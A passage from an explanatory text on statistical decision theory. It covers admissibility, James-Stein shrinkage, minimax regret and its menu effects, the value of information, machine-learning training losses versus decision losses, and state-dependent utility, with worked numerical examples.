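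Many statistical problems have infinitely many states, and some admissible rules are then limits of Bayes rules without being Bayes rules themselves. For example, the Bayes estimate of a single normal mean under squared error combines a prior guess with the average of the data. As the prior becomes vaguer, the estimate approaches the plain average, but no ordinary prior gives exactly that average. The main result of *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) is that, under weak conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes rule, some Bayes rule has no greater risk in any state.

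A prior therefore weights states much as the accountant's formula weighted pay and leave, and as Harsanyi's theorem weights goals. With a 20% prior probability of infection, the doctor accepts one extra unit of risk for infected patients if this reduces the risk for healthy patients, who are four times as common, by at least a quarter of a unit. But Wald's theorem does not show that the doctor believes the prior. Wald himself rejected Bayesian views of probability and used priors mainly as a mathematical tool.

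The theorem also gives little guidance on which admissible rule is good. Under squared error, estimating a quantity as 7 regardless of the data is admissible, because no other rule does as well if the true value is 7. An admissible rule can even have a higher risk than an inadmissible one in some cases. If the patient is infected, never treating, which is admissible, has a risk of 9, while treating only after a negative result, which is inadmissible, has a risk of 7.2.

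### Adding up errors about different things

An estimate may look sensible and still be inadmissible. Suppose an education department wants to know how far above or below the national average each of ten schools scores on a test. It has one estimate per school, with independent, normally distributed errors, scaled so that each error has variance 1. The obvious policy is to report the estimates unchanged. Each then has an expected squared error of 1, so the total is 10.

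The statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein found a policy with a lower total, whatever the true scores are. Let S be the sum of the squares of the ten estimates. The department multiplies every estimate by

1 − 8/S.

If S is 32, for instance, it reduces every estimate by a quarter, so a school that scored 4 points above the national average gets an estimate of 3 points above it.

*Statistical Decision Theory* gives the proof. With p means and a number a in place of 8 in the formula, shrinking adds a²E(1/S) to the total expected squared error and subtracts 2a(p − 2)E(1/S). The total falls if a is between 0 and 2(p − 2), which is possible only with three or more means. It falls most when a is p − 2, which is 8 for ten schools. If all ten schools are exactly average, the total drops from 10 to 2.

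The result holds even for unrelated means, such as a school's test score, the weight of a whale and the price of wheat, as long as the estimates have errors of the right kind. Statisticians found this hard to believe when Stein published it in 1956. But the formula does not lower the expected error for every individual mean. Suppose nine schools are exactly average and one is truly 5 points above average. The expected squared errors are then as follows.

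| | Original estimates | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| School 5 points above average | 1 | 2.68 |
| Each of the other nine | 1 | 0.59 |
| Total | 10 | 7.96 |

Shrinking makes the estimate for the outstanding school much worse, but it lowers the total error because the other schools' estimates improve by more in total. Calling this an improvement assumes that errors about one school can be traded one for one against errors about another. If the department planned to copy the best school's methods, it might consider errors about that school three times as important. The weighted total would then be 12 for the original estimates and 13.3 after shrinking. In this example, shrinking gives the lower total only when the weight is below about 2.2. The head of the outstanding school could also object that accurate figures for other schools don't help hers, and the theorem doesn't refute that objection.

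By the complete class theorem, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules, but the example shows that some of these limits are inadmissible. With three or more means, the unshrunk estimates are still a limit of Bayes rules, as they are with a single mean, but they are inadmissible. *Statistical Decision Theory* notes that applied statisticians still mostly use unshrunk estimates.

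### Paying for data

Better data would reduce all of these errors, but collecting it takes effort. In 1943 a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, complained to the statistician Allen Wallis about how many shells the navy had to fire in tests. He said an experienced expert would often see after a few hundred rounds that a new method was clearly better or worse. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman suspected that a better test was possible and took the problem to Wald.

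Wald's answer, the sequential test, gives three options after each observation: accept the hypothesis, reject it or make another observation. On average, it needs considerably fewer observations than the best fixed-size tests with the same error rates. The US government kept the method secret until 1945. But testing one item at a time isn't always practical. Wald points out that an agricultural trial may take so long that planting one plot at a time would make the results almost worthless.

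In Wald's general theory, the risk of a rule is its expected loss plus the expected cost of the observations. Suppose a company wants to estimate the average weight of its parcels, which vary with a standard deviation of 20 grams. Weighing a parcel costs $1, and the company loses $1 for each squared gram of error in the estimate. With n parcels, the expected squared error of the average is 20²/n, so the total risk in dollars is

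n + 400/n.

| Parcels weighed | Cost of weighing | Expected cost of error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| 20 | $20 | $20 | **$40** |
| 40 | $40 | $10 | $50 |

The slope is 1 − 400/n², which is zero at n = 20. Below 20, another weighing reduces the expected cost of error by more than a dollar, and from 20 on it reduces it by less. If each squared gram of error cost $4 instead, the total would be n + 1,600/n and the company should weigh 40 parcels. Without a rate for converting squared grams of error into dollars, the company could not work out the right number.

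### Fisher's objection

A company may know what its errors cost, but a scientist usually does not. Ronald Fisher, the most prominent statistician of Wald's time, thought this made the decision-theoretic approach wrong for science. Giocoli quotes him as writing in 1955 that "in inductive inference we introduce no cost functions for faulty judgments". Fisher argued that scientists should not try to evaluate the consequences of such errors, or even assume that anyone can. For example, someone who measures the strength of a metal cannot foresee whether other people will use the figure to build bridges or toys. If the一measurement depended on the damage a collapsed bridge would cause, the toy maker would get the wrong figure.

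The statistician Jerzy Neyman, whose idea of "inductive behavior" Wald had adopted, replied to Fisher the following year, complaining that a school of thought had grown up around Wald's work and bypassed Fisher without his noticing (Neyman, 1956). That may have been true, but it does not show that a scientist needs a loss function.

Wald had already conceded part of the objection, writing that it may be difficult to put numbers on the losses from accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis. He suggested that in such cases a statistician could use a simple loss function that is 0 for correct decisions and 1 for wrong ones. With this loss, the Bayes rule is to accept the most probable hypothesis. But giving every error a loss of 1 is also a judgment that all errors are equally serious, and according to *Statistical Decision Theory*, it is probably not a good approximation to most real losses.

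A better answer is to separate the evidence from the decision. A laboratory can report that a patient has a 15% chance of infection without knowing what the doctor thinks of misses and false alarms. A doctor with a threshold of 10% will treat the patient, and one with a threshold of 20% will not. Similarly, the scientist can publish a full range of probabilities for the strength of the metal, and the bridge builder and the toy maker can each apply their own loss function. This agrees with Fisher about what scientists should report. (It still requires probabilities for the states, which Fisher would not have granted in general.)

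The separation breaks down when the scientist has to give a single figure, since the mean and the median may differ. In *An Axiomatisation of Error Intolerant Estimation*, Brand (2024) tries to narrow the choice. Brand proves that a new class of estimators is optimal for a range of problems that includes scientific inference. These estimators depend on a loss function that someone else supplies, but Brand also considers the case where nobody supplies one and uses a few assumptions instead. A reader who rejects those assumptions still needs a way to choose between the mean and the median.

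Scientists also weigh errors when they accept or reject hypotheses, even if they never say how bad each error would be. In the approach that Neyman developed with Egon Pearson, a researcher limits the rate of one error and then makes the other as rare as possible. Wald thought such a limit might be desirable when the errors differ completely in kind, for example when one leads to deaths and the other only loses money. Setting a limit seems to avoid the need to measure both errors on one scale.

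But a fixed limit can imply very different exchange rates in different studies. Suppose a researcher is testing a drug that is equally likely to work or not. The trial's result averages 0 if the drug is useless and 3 if it works, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The researcher declares success if the result is above 1.645, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the drug is useless and a miss about 9% of the time when it works. A result at the cut-off is about 1.5 times as probable if the drug works as if it doesn't, so the cut-off minimises expected loss only if a false alarm is about 1.5 times as bad as a miss.

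Suppose the researcher runs a trial with nearly three times as many patients, so that a working drug would give a result of around 5 on the same scale. Keeping the 5% limit leaves the cut-off at 1.645, but a result at that point is now about 72 times as probable if the drug is useless as if it works. The old cut-off is right only if a miss is 72 times as bad as a false alarm. With it, the researcher would miss a working drug only about 0.04% of the time but still approve a useless one 5% of the time. Few researchers would deliberately choose that balance, and no change in the drug or the patients justifies it. A researcher who raised the cut-off to reduce false alarms would be using a loss function, at least roughly.

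## Is a loss simply a negative utility?

The traveller's cost for each route was 20 minus its utility, so the loss was the negative utility plus a constant. The doctor's loss instead measures how far the outcome falls short of the best the doctor could have done for that patient. It is therefore zero both for treating an infected patient and for leaving a healthy patient alone, even though the healthy patient is better off.

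Both kinds of loss are in common use. If U(θ, a) is the utility of action a in state θ, the first is

L(θ, a) = −U(θ, a),

and the second is

L(θ, a) = max U(θ, a′) − U(θ, a),

where the maximum is over all the available actions a′. This second quantity is called regret, or opportunity loss. Savage defined loss this way in a 1951 review of Wald's work, where, as Giocoli reports, the formula was L(a, s) = max I(a′, s) − I(a, s), with I for income and s for the state. The two definitions agree only if the best available utility is zero in every state. Wald's typical examples had this property, and Savage assumed that Wald meant regret until Wald told him otherwise.

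Savage avoided the word "regret" because it sounds like an emotion and suggests that the agent finds out what they missed. In the Allais case, regret was a feeling that someone might pay to avoid. Here the word means only a difference between two utilities, which exists even if the agent never learns the state.

MIT lecture notes on decision theory (2003) state that "U = −L gives a utility function, but not necessarily conversely". In the notes, a loss can't be negative and is often zero for every correct decision, while utilities can have either sign and the best one available can vary from state to state. Subtracting each utility from the best one available in the same state gives a regret. The regrets alone aren't enough to recover the utilities, because the subtraction removes all information about which states are better to be in.

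### Adding the same number to every action

Regret is −U plus the best utility available in the state. That second term depends on the state but not on the action. It turns out that adding any such term, k(θ), to a loss function leaves many decisions unchanged. For given probabilities,

E[L(θ, a) + k(θ)] = E[L(θ, a)] + E[k(θ)].

The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't change which action has the lowest expected loss. This is also true after the agent updates the probabilities on new data. An agent who minimises expected regret therefore makes the same Bayes decisions as one who maximises expected utility.

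Admissibility doesn't change either. In each state, the risk of every decision rule goes up by the same k(θ), so a rule that had lower risk than another in that state still does.

The averages have to be finite. Suppose k(θ) is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite. Every action then has an infinite expected loss, and the agent can no longer compare them.

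The proof also assumes that the action doesn't affect the probabilities of the states, which matters in practice. These utilities lead to exactly the doctor's losses from the previous section:

| | Patient is infected | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | −20 | −1 |
| Do not treat | −29 | 0 |

Suppose 20% of patients are infected, and a free and harmless vaccine would reduce this to 10%. Without the vaccine, the doctor should treat everyone, which gives an expected utility of −4.8 and an expected regret of 0.8. With the vaccine, treating everyone is still as good as any alternative, and gives an expected utility of −2.9 and an expected regret of 0.9. The vaccine makes patients much better off on average, but it slightly increases expected regret because more patients now receive treatment they don't need. A doctor who looked only at regret would turn the vaccine down. (The doctor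 could avoid this mistake by counting vaccination as an action and defining the state as whether the patient would be infected with the vaccine and whether they would be without it. Vaccination doesn't change that state.)

### When the worst case decides

However, adding k(θ) can change the minimax choice, because it can change which state is the worst. Suppose a trader is choosing between selling ice cream and sandwiches at tomorrow's market. Wet days are bad for both.

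| | Utility if dry | Utility if wet | Regret if dry | Regret if wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sandwiches | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

If the probability of dry weather is p, ice cream has an expected utility of 10p and sandwiches have 4p + (1 − p). Ice cream is better when

10p > 1 + 3p, so p > 1/7.

The expected regrets are 1 − p for ice cream and 6p for sandwiches, so ice cream again wins when p is above 1/7.

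Suppose the trader has no idea how likely rain is and uses minimax. With L = −U, the largest loss is 0 for ice cream and −1 for sandwiches, so the trader sells sandwiches, giving up 6 on a dry day to gain 1 on a wet one. With regret as the loss, the largest loss is 1 for ice cream and 6 for sandwiches, so the trader sells ice cream.

The first trader's choice can also change for reasons unrelated to the goods. Suppose the market charges every stall a fee worth 20 on dry days, whatever it sells. The utilities on a dry day become −10 for ice cream and −16 for sandwiches. Dry days are now the worst case, so a trader who applies minimax to −U switches to ice cream. The regrets stay the same because the fee cancels out. Savage makes the same point with a guessing game in which the player pays a tax or receives a bonus that doesn't depend on the guess.

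Savage considered minimax on −U "utterly untenable for statistics", mainly because it can lead people to ignore evidence. He describes someone with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another has a utility of −1 in either case. Using it has a utility of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. The only way to be sure of losing no more than 1 is to throw the ladder away, whatever a test shows.

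Minimizing worst-case regret leads to a more sensible decision. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. If a test is right 95% of the time, following it has an expected regret of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 when the ladder is defective and 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 when it is sound. Following the test is much better than always throwing the ladder away, because its worst-case expected regret is 0.45 rather than 2.

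The same problem can arise in medicine. Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients, and a trial has tested a new one. Any rule that sometimes recommends the new treatment could do so when it is slightly worse. Someone who maximises the worst-case cure rate therefore keeps the old treatment even if the new one cured every patient in the trial. Manski (2020), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, prefers minimax regret partly for this reason. When nothing is known beforehand about either of two treatments, minimax regret means choosing whichever did better in the trial.

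Manski also compares that rule with a conventional test that limits one kind of error to 5%. The regret in each state is the probability of choosing the worse treatment times the difference in success rates. With 145 patients on each treatment, the worst-case regret is 0.01 for picking the better performer, or about one lost success per hundred patients on average, and 0.05 for the conventional test, or about five. The test does worse because it requires strong evidence before a switch, so patients may stay on an inferior treatment.

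Using regret doesn't always prevent people from ignoring evidence. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, gives an example in which minimax regret ignores evidence and minimax on −U does not. For sequential choices between two final actions, Parmigiani proves that any payoff table with at least three states has some experiment for which minimax ignores the evidence, whether or not the payoffs are regrets. The ladder example has only two states, so it makes regret look safer than it is.

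### How an unwanted option can change the choice

Suppose the trader could also sell umbrellas, with a utility of 0 on a dry day and 8 on a wet one. The best utility available on a wet day rises from 1 to 8, so the regret for choosing each of the other goods changes.

| | Utility if dry | Utility if wet | Regret if dry | Regret if wet | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
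| Sandwiches | 4 | 1 | 6 | 7 | **7** |
| Umbrellas | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Under minimax regret, the trader now switches from ice cream to sandwiches, even though they don't want to sell umbrellas. Yet sandwiches lose to each of the other goods when only two are compared. Against ice cream, the largest regret is 6 for sandwiches and 1 for ice cream. Against umbrellas, it is 7 for sandwiches and 4 for umbrellas.

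The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection in 1954. In a passage that Manski quotes, he argued that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Savage compares switching choices because of such an option to telling a butcher that you will have a duck instead of a chicken because he has geese.

No utility function over the three goods can describe this trader, because removing a rejected option changes what they pick. The same was true of the holidaymaker who crossed out hotels in stages. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a similar example. Ida, who minimises regret, is indifferent between three of her four actions. When one of those three is no longer available, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. An agent can therefore calculate regret from utilities, but the resulting choices may not fit any utility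 function.

Someone who maximises expected utility never switches in this way. With umbrellas available, they sell ice cream if the probability of dry weather is above 4/9 and umbrellas if it is below. Sandwiches are not best at any probability, because tossing a coin between ice cream and umbrellas gives an expected utility of 5 on a dry day and 4 on a wet one, which is better than sandwiches in both cases.

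If the trader can decide by chance, minimax regret favours picking ice cream with probability 5/9 and umbrellas with probability 4/9, so it doesn't lead to sandwiches either. This mixture keeps expected regret to about 4.4 in both states. But Savage shows that a similar switch can happen even when people can randomise. Consider three options whose utilities in two states are (9, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 9). Their largest regrets are 9, 3 and 9, so minimax regret favours the second. Adding an option with utilities (18, −21) raises the largest regrets of the original three to 9, 12 and 18, while the new option's is 30. Minimax regret now favours the first option, and no random mixture does better.

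Avoiding these switches without using probabilities has its own drawback. Stoye (2011) shows that the axiom that favours minimax regret over maximising the worst-case utility is von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the trader sells what they choose or runs a friend's umbrella stall instead. The expected utilities of choosing ice cream are now 5 if dry and 4 if wet, and those of choosing sandwiches are 2 and 4.5. A trader who looks only at the lowest utility used to prefer sandwiches, by 1 to 0, but now prefers ice cream, by 4 to 2. The friend's stall is equally likely whichever they choose, so by independence it should make no difference. Under minimax regret it makes none, because it halves all the original regrets and leaves ice cream ahead. Maximising expected utility would both avoid the switches and satisfy independence, but it requires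 a probability of rain.

Extra options also have a limited effect on minimax regret. A new option changes the regrets of the others only if it would be the best one in some state. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the decoy effect, in which a shop makes one product look more attractive by placing a plainly worse version next to it. For example, adding stale sandwiches to the trader's options would change nothing. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps this restriction as an axiom in a newer version of minimax regret.

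The restriction doesn't prevent all manipulation. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option with the lowest cost in some scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds another option with suitable costs. Sandwiches were the best choice for a wet day before umbrellas became an option, and adding umbrellas made sandwiches the minimax regret choice. A consultant who wanted a council to approve a particular flood defence could do the same by adding a scheme that nobody intends to build.

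Savage accepts that it would be absurd to say that minimax regret identifies the best action, but he thinks it can be a useful rule of thumb when an agent's probabilities are too vague to rely on. It works best when the largest possible regret is small. Someone who follows the rule can then tell a critic the most they could lose by it, while the option the critic prefers might turn out far worse.

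He also thinks that the switch makes more sense for groups. Suppose the trader has a partner, and one of them is certain that it will be dry while the other is certain that it will be wet. With only ice cream and sandwiches to choose from, the pessimist gives up just 1 by agreeing to ice cream. When they could sell umbrellas, agreeing to ice cream costs the pessimist 8, and sandwiches become a compromise in which the partners give up 6 and 7. In Savage's version, a committee that is about to order chicken for a banquet hears that goose is available and settles on duck. (The rule isn't very democratic, as he admits, because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or fifty do.)

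Manski argues that the switch is harmful only if it makes the agent worse off. If minimax regret recommends a single action, no available alternative is at least as good in every state and better in one. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on which alternatives are available. Sandwiches meet Manski's condition when the trader can choose only among the three goods, but not if the trader can also toss a coin.

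Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats such switches as a sign of ambiguity, meaning that the agent has no definite probabilities for the states. If so, even rough probabilities might help. Suppose the trader is confident that the chance of dry weather is between 30% and 60%. With all three goods available, the largest expected regret in that range is 5.6 for ice cream, 6.7 for sandwiches and 6 for umbrellas, so the trader sells ice cream, as they would if umbrellas weren't available. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, also weight each candidate set of probabilities by how seriously the agent takes it. Even with these refinements, minimax regret is better thought of as a way to limit how far an uninformed choice can fall short, since it isn't a good way to rank options in general.

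### What a perfect forecast is worth

Regret also measures the value of information. Suppose dry and wet weather are equally likely and the trader can sell only ice cream or sandwiches. Selling ice cream has an expected utility of 5, the best available without a forecast. With a perfect forecast, the trader would sell ice cream on dry days and sandwiches on wet ones, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. The forecast is therefore worth 0.5. Selling ice cream has a regret of 0 on a dry day and 1 on a wet one, so its expected regret is also 0.5.

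The two are always equal. The expected regret of an action is

E[max U(θ, a′)] − E[U(θ, a)].

The first term is the utility the agent would get on average if it always knew the state. Expected regret is smallest when the second term is largest, so the agent minimizes it by choosing the action with the highest expected utility. This minimum is the expected utility with perfect information minus the best expected utility without it, which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. Boncompte Pons (2018) credits the result to a 1967 paper by Szaniawski.

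With umbrellas available, the trader would still sell ice cream at even odds, but a perfect forecast would now be worth 4, eight times as much as before. This increase seems quite reasonable, unlike the switch to sandwiches, because the trader would use the forecast to decide when to sell umbrellas.

An imperfect forecast can't be worth more than a perfect one, and may be worth nothing. Suppose a forecast is right 80% of the time. When it predicts rain, the chance of dry weather is 20%, and ice cream is a better choice than sandwiches whenever that chance is above 1/7. A trader with only those two goods would sell ice cream whatever the forecast, so it would be worth nothing to them. If the trader could also sell umbrellas, they would do so whenever the forecast predicted rain. This would raise their expected utility from 5 to 7.2, so the forecast would be worth 2.2.

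The doctor's losses are regrets, so they can be read in the same way. When 20% of patients were infected, the best policy without a test had an expected loss of 0.8, which is therefore the value of a perfect test. The 80% accurate test reduced the expected loss to 0.52, so it was worth 0.28, about a third as much as a perfect test.

These values apply to an agent who maximises expected utility. Boncompte Pons notes Szaniawski's point that the value of perfect information depends on the agent's decision rule. A trader who sells ice cream or sandwiches and cares only about the worst case can guarantee a utility of 1 by selling sandwiches. With a perfect forecast, the worst case is still a wet day with a utility of 1. The trader would therefore pay nothing for the forecast, just as tests were of no use to the cautious ladder owner.

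### Losing money, losing utility and loss aversion

In everyday speech a loss is usually an amount of money. Minimising expected money lost can lead to different choices from minimising expected utility lost, and loss aversion is a separate idea. Suppose the same person with $400 and a utility of √w must choose between losing $160 for certain and an even chance of losing $300 or nothing. Smaller numbers are better in this table.

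| Measure | Certain loss of $160 | Even chance of losing $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected money lost | $160 | **$150** |
| Expected utility lost, starting from √400 = 20 | **4.5** | 5 |
| Badness by Tversky and Kahneman's estimates | 196 | **155** |

The gamble costs less money on average, but this person should take the certain loss, since they prefer a sure $240 to the gamble. Adding a k(θ) can't remove this disagreement, because it changes the loss for both options by the same amount in each state, whereas the square root makes the second $150 of a loss matter more than the first. A company that uses dollars as its loss function assumes that each dollar matters equally.

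Loss aversion depends on a reference point, which the person with utility √w does not have. The last row applies Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates to someone who starts from $400, and that person would rather gamble. Loss aversion does not cause this preference, because neither option offers a gain. Removing the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 would reduce the figures to 87 and 69 without changing their order. Removing it could change the order only if one of the options included a gain.

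Regret uses a different reference point from loss aversion. A trader who breaks even selling ice cream in the rain has lost nothing compared with that morning. But if they could have made 8 by selling umbrellas, their regret is 8.

### Training losses in machine learning

In machine learning, engineers give a computer program many examples and have it adjust its own settings to reduce a number called the training loss. This number may or may not reflect what anyone wants. A forecasting game that Savage takes from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann helps to show the difference. A player watches some tosses of a biased coin and then states a probability q that the next toss will be heads. The player pays a fine of (1 − q)² if it is heads and q² if it is tails. If the true probability is p, the expected fine is

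p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the player's regret, and the second is a term k(θ) that no forecast can reduce. A player who applies minimax to the whole fine always says 50%, even after seeing a thousand heads in a row, because this keeps the expected fine at 1/4. A player who applies minimax to the regret uses the evidence, and would say about 77% after 80 heads in 100 tosses.

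Engineers often use the same squared error to train programs that predict probabilities. Suppose two programs estimate each patient's chance of infection for the doctor, who treats anyone above 10%. Half the patients really have a 5% chance of infection, and the other half have a 15% chance.

| | Estimate for 5% patients | Estimate for 15% patients | Average squared error | Doctor's average loss |
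|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 5% | 9% | **0.0893** | 0.90 |
| Program B | 0% | 25% | 0.0938 | **0.65** |

Program A has the lower squared error, but the doctor should prefer program B. A's estimate of 9% leads the doctor to leave the higher-risk patients untreated, while B's estimates are on the right side of the threshold. Squared error is a stand-in here for what the doctor cares about, which is misses and false alarms.

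Engineers have good reasons to use such stand-ins. The squared error is lowest when every estimate equals the true probability, and a program with perfect estimates would suit a doctor with any threshold. The squared error also changes smoothly as the program's settings change, so the computer can calculate which small adjustments reduce it. The doctor's loss changes only when an estimate crosses the threshold, so most small adjustments don't affect it. But real programs are never perfect, and the choice of training loss affects which errors remain.

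Some training losses represent someone's preferences. Suppose a delivery company pays customers $9 for each minute a parcel is late and wastes $1 for each minute a driver arrives early. If it trains a program to predict delivery times with those costs as the loss, a lower training loss means a lower expected cost, at least if future deliveries resemble past ones. The loss represents the company's preference for lower costs, whether or not the program has preferences of its own.

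We can distinguish a training loss from a negative utility by asking whether anyone would pay to lower it if nothing else changed. A third program that gave the doctor perfect estimates of 5% and 15% would have a lower squared error than program B but lead to the same treatments, so the doctor would have no reason to pay more for it unless they also used the estimates for something else, such as deciding which patients to see first.

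The raw training loss can be misleading even as a measure of accuracy. Program A's loss is 0.0893, but 0.0875 of that comes from the p(1 − p) term, which no program could remove without more information about the patients. Only the remaining 0.0018 is regret. Another program might have a loss of 0.05 on patients whose infections are easy to predict and still be much further from the best possible estimates.

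## In what units is a loss measured, and does the unit matter?

The traveller counted losses in dollars, and the doctor counted them in needless treatments. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies every loss by 100 and doesn't change any decision. But some units are worth more in one state than in another, and then the choice of unit can change the decision.

Suppose a company has to sign one of two contracts today and pay in a year. One costs €1 million and the other costs $1 million. By then, a euro will be worth either $0.50 or $2, and the company considers these equally likely. The rates are extreme to keep the arithmetic simple. The costs below are in millions.

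| Contract | Dollars if the euro is weak | Dollars if it is strong | Average in dollars | Euros if the euro is weak | Euros if it is strong | Average in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro contract | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| Dollar contract | 1 | 1 | **1** | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2013) study problems of this kind in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*. An accountant who works in dollars will choose the dollar contract, because it has the lower average cost and the lower worst case, and one who works in euros will choose the euro contract for the same reasons. Minimax regret doesn't settle the choice either, because the largest regret in dollars is 1 for the euro contract and 0.5 for the dollar contract, and these figures swap when regret is measured in euros.

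The right choice depends on what the company does with its money. If it earns and spends only dollars, a dollar may be worth the same to it in both states. A euro is then worth four times as much to it when the euro is strong as when it is weak, but the euro accountant's average gives euros in both states the same weight.

### Changing the loss and the prior together

This company can still do its accounts in euros if it also changes the probabilities. Let c(θ) be the value of a euro in dollars, which is 0.5 in the weak state and 2 in the strong one. Dividing a loss in dollars by c(θ) converts it to euros. To offset that division, the company multiplies the prior probability of each state by c(θ), which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. Dividing both by their total, 1.25, gives new probabilities of 0.2 for the weak state and 0.8 for the strong one.

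With these weights the euro contract has an expected loss of €1 million, and the dollar contract has

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The dollar contract is better again, and by the same ratio as before, since 1 is to 0.8 as 1.25 is to 1.

The same repair works for any positive c(θ) with a finite average. If C is the average of c(θ) under the original prior, then

Σ [p(θ)c(θ)/C] × [L(θ, a)/c(θ)] = (1/C) × Σ p(θ)L(θ, a).

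Each c(θ) cancels, so the expected loss of every action is divided by C, and the actions stay in the same order. This remains true after the agent updates on new data, because the data multiply both priors by the same factors.

Adding a term k(θ) that doesn't depend on the action also leaves Bayes decisions alone, as with regret. Putting the two changes together gives

L*(θ, a) = L(θ, a)/c(θ) + k(θ), with p*(θ) = p(θ)c(θ)/C.

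If an agent has preferences between all the ways of assigning lotteries to states, these are the only changes that preserve all those preferences under expected loss. They also preserve admissibility, since they never change which of two rules has the lower risk in a given state. They may change which rule is minimax, because minimax uses no prior that could be adjusted to offset the change of unit. Someone who uses minimax therefore has to decide, at least implicitly, that a unit of loss is equally bad in every state.

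### How much a state matters and how probable it is

The company still thinks the two exchange rates are equally likely. The weights of 0.2 and 0.8 combine that belief with the value of a euro in each state, which is higher when the euro is strong. An outsider who saw only the company's decisions could not tell how much of each weight came from the belief and how much from the value of a euro.

The doctor's case shows how far apart two people's beliefs can be without any difference in what they do. The first doctor considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm and treats patients whose chance of infection is above 10%. A second doctor considers the two errors equally bad and treats patients above 50%, but is much more pessimistic. Where the first believes that a patient has a 15% chance of infection, the second believes it is 61%, because

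(0.15 × 9) / (0.15 × 9 + 0.85 × 1) ≈ 0.61.

If the second doctor's starting estimates always differ from the first's in this way, the two will treat the same patients after every test result. But if they used minimax with the 80% accurate test, the first would treat 8/13 of patients with negative results, while the second would follow the test.

Seidenfeld (2021), in *Some strategic aspects of forecasting with strictly proper scoring rules*, states the general result. We can replace the probabilities of any agent who maximises expected utility with any others that give zero to the same states, and keep its preferences exactly the same by rescaling its utilities separately in each state. These preferences therefore show which states the agent has ruled out, but nothing more about its probabilities unless we assume something about its utilities.

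The statistician Herman Rubin had reached much the same conclusion in a different way. In 1947 he was a researcher at the Cowles Commission, an economics institute in Chicago, where his colleagues were trying to extend von Neumann and Morgenstern's work to unknown states. He recalls in *Conversations with Herman Rubin* (Bock, 2004) that he saw one extra axiom was enough. He did not publish the result until 1987.

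Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, describes Rubin's argument, which begins with what an agent would choose from each set of options, including random mixtures of them. Removing options the agent would not have chosen must not change the choice. Another axiom, nicknamed "nature isn't against you", requires that if chance will select one of several decision problems, the agent decide each as if it were the only one. With some technical conditions, these axioms give the agent a utility function for each known state. A further axiom, equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, covers the case where the state is unknown. The agent's overall utility is then a weighted sum of its utilities in the separate states (or an integral, if there are infinitely many).

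The weights don't have to be probabilities. Each state's utility function has an arbitrary unit, so if the agent has probabilities pᵢ and we multiply the utilities in state i by aᵢ, the weight on the original utilities becomes pᵢaᵢ. Rubin compared this to combining the utilities of different people. We can't tell from an agent's choices within each state how to compare its scales for different states, just as we couldn't tell from the nurse's and the colleague's choices how to compare theirs. Dividing the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 doesn't make them the agent's beliefs.

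According to Wechsler, Rubin looked for a consistent alternative to Bayesian decisions but failed to find one, because an agent that meets his axioms still maximises a weighted sum. For many decisions, being unable to separate belief from utility does no harm. The doctor only needs to know whether nine times the probability of infection is greater than the probability of health, and can find out without saying which part of the comparison is belief.

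### The assumption that hides the problem

Savage's theorem and the Anscombe-Aumann theorem both give the agent a single set of probabilities, but only by assuming that a prize has the same utility in every state. Economists call an agent's utility state-dependent when the utility of the same prize varies with the state.

Suppose a woman's husband is about to have an operation, and she thinks he has a 50% chance of recovering. If he recovers, they will travel together, and an extra dollar will be worth three times as much to her as it would otherwise. She is therefore indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if he recovers and one that pays $300 if he does not. Someone who assumes a dollar is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she thinks he has a 75% chance of recovering.

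Her choices may not reveal the mistake. The axioms require an agent to rank prizes in the same order in every state, so they rule out preferring umbrellas to ice cream in the rain and ice cream to umbrellas in the sun. But this woman always prefers more money to less, and she may be equally willing to gamble with it in both states. Her preferences can meet every axiom even though her utility scale is three times as large in one state as in the other. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, argues that Savage's probabilities are unique only by the convention that an act with the same consequence in every state also has the same utility in every state. Karni points out that no choice between Savage's acts could refute this convention.

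Savage answered the bathing suit example by describing outcomes more fully. Here, "$100 and a healthy husband" would be a different outcome from "$100 and a sick husband", and each could have a fixed value. But Savage's theorem also requires preferences about acts that lead to the same outcome in every state. One such act would give the woman $100 and a healthy husband even if the operation had failed, which she might be able to imagine but nobody could offer her.

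### Paying people to report their probabilities

Someone who wants to know the woman's probability might ask her and pay her for accuracy. They would need a scoring rule, a formula that sets a forecaster's payment based on the forecast and the outcome. The last section's forecasting game used a scoring rule called the Brier score, a squared fine that was lowest on average for an honest forecast.

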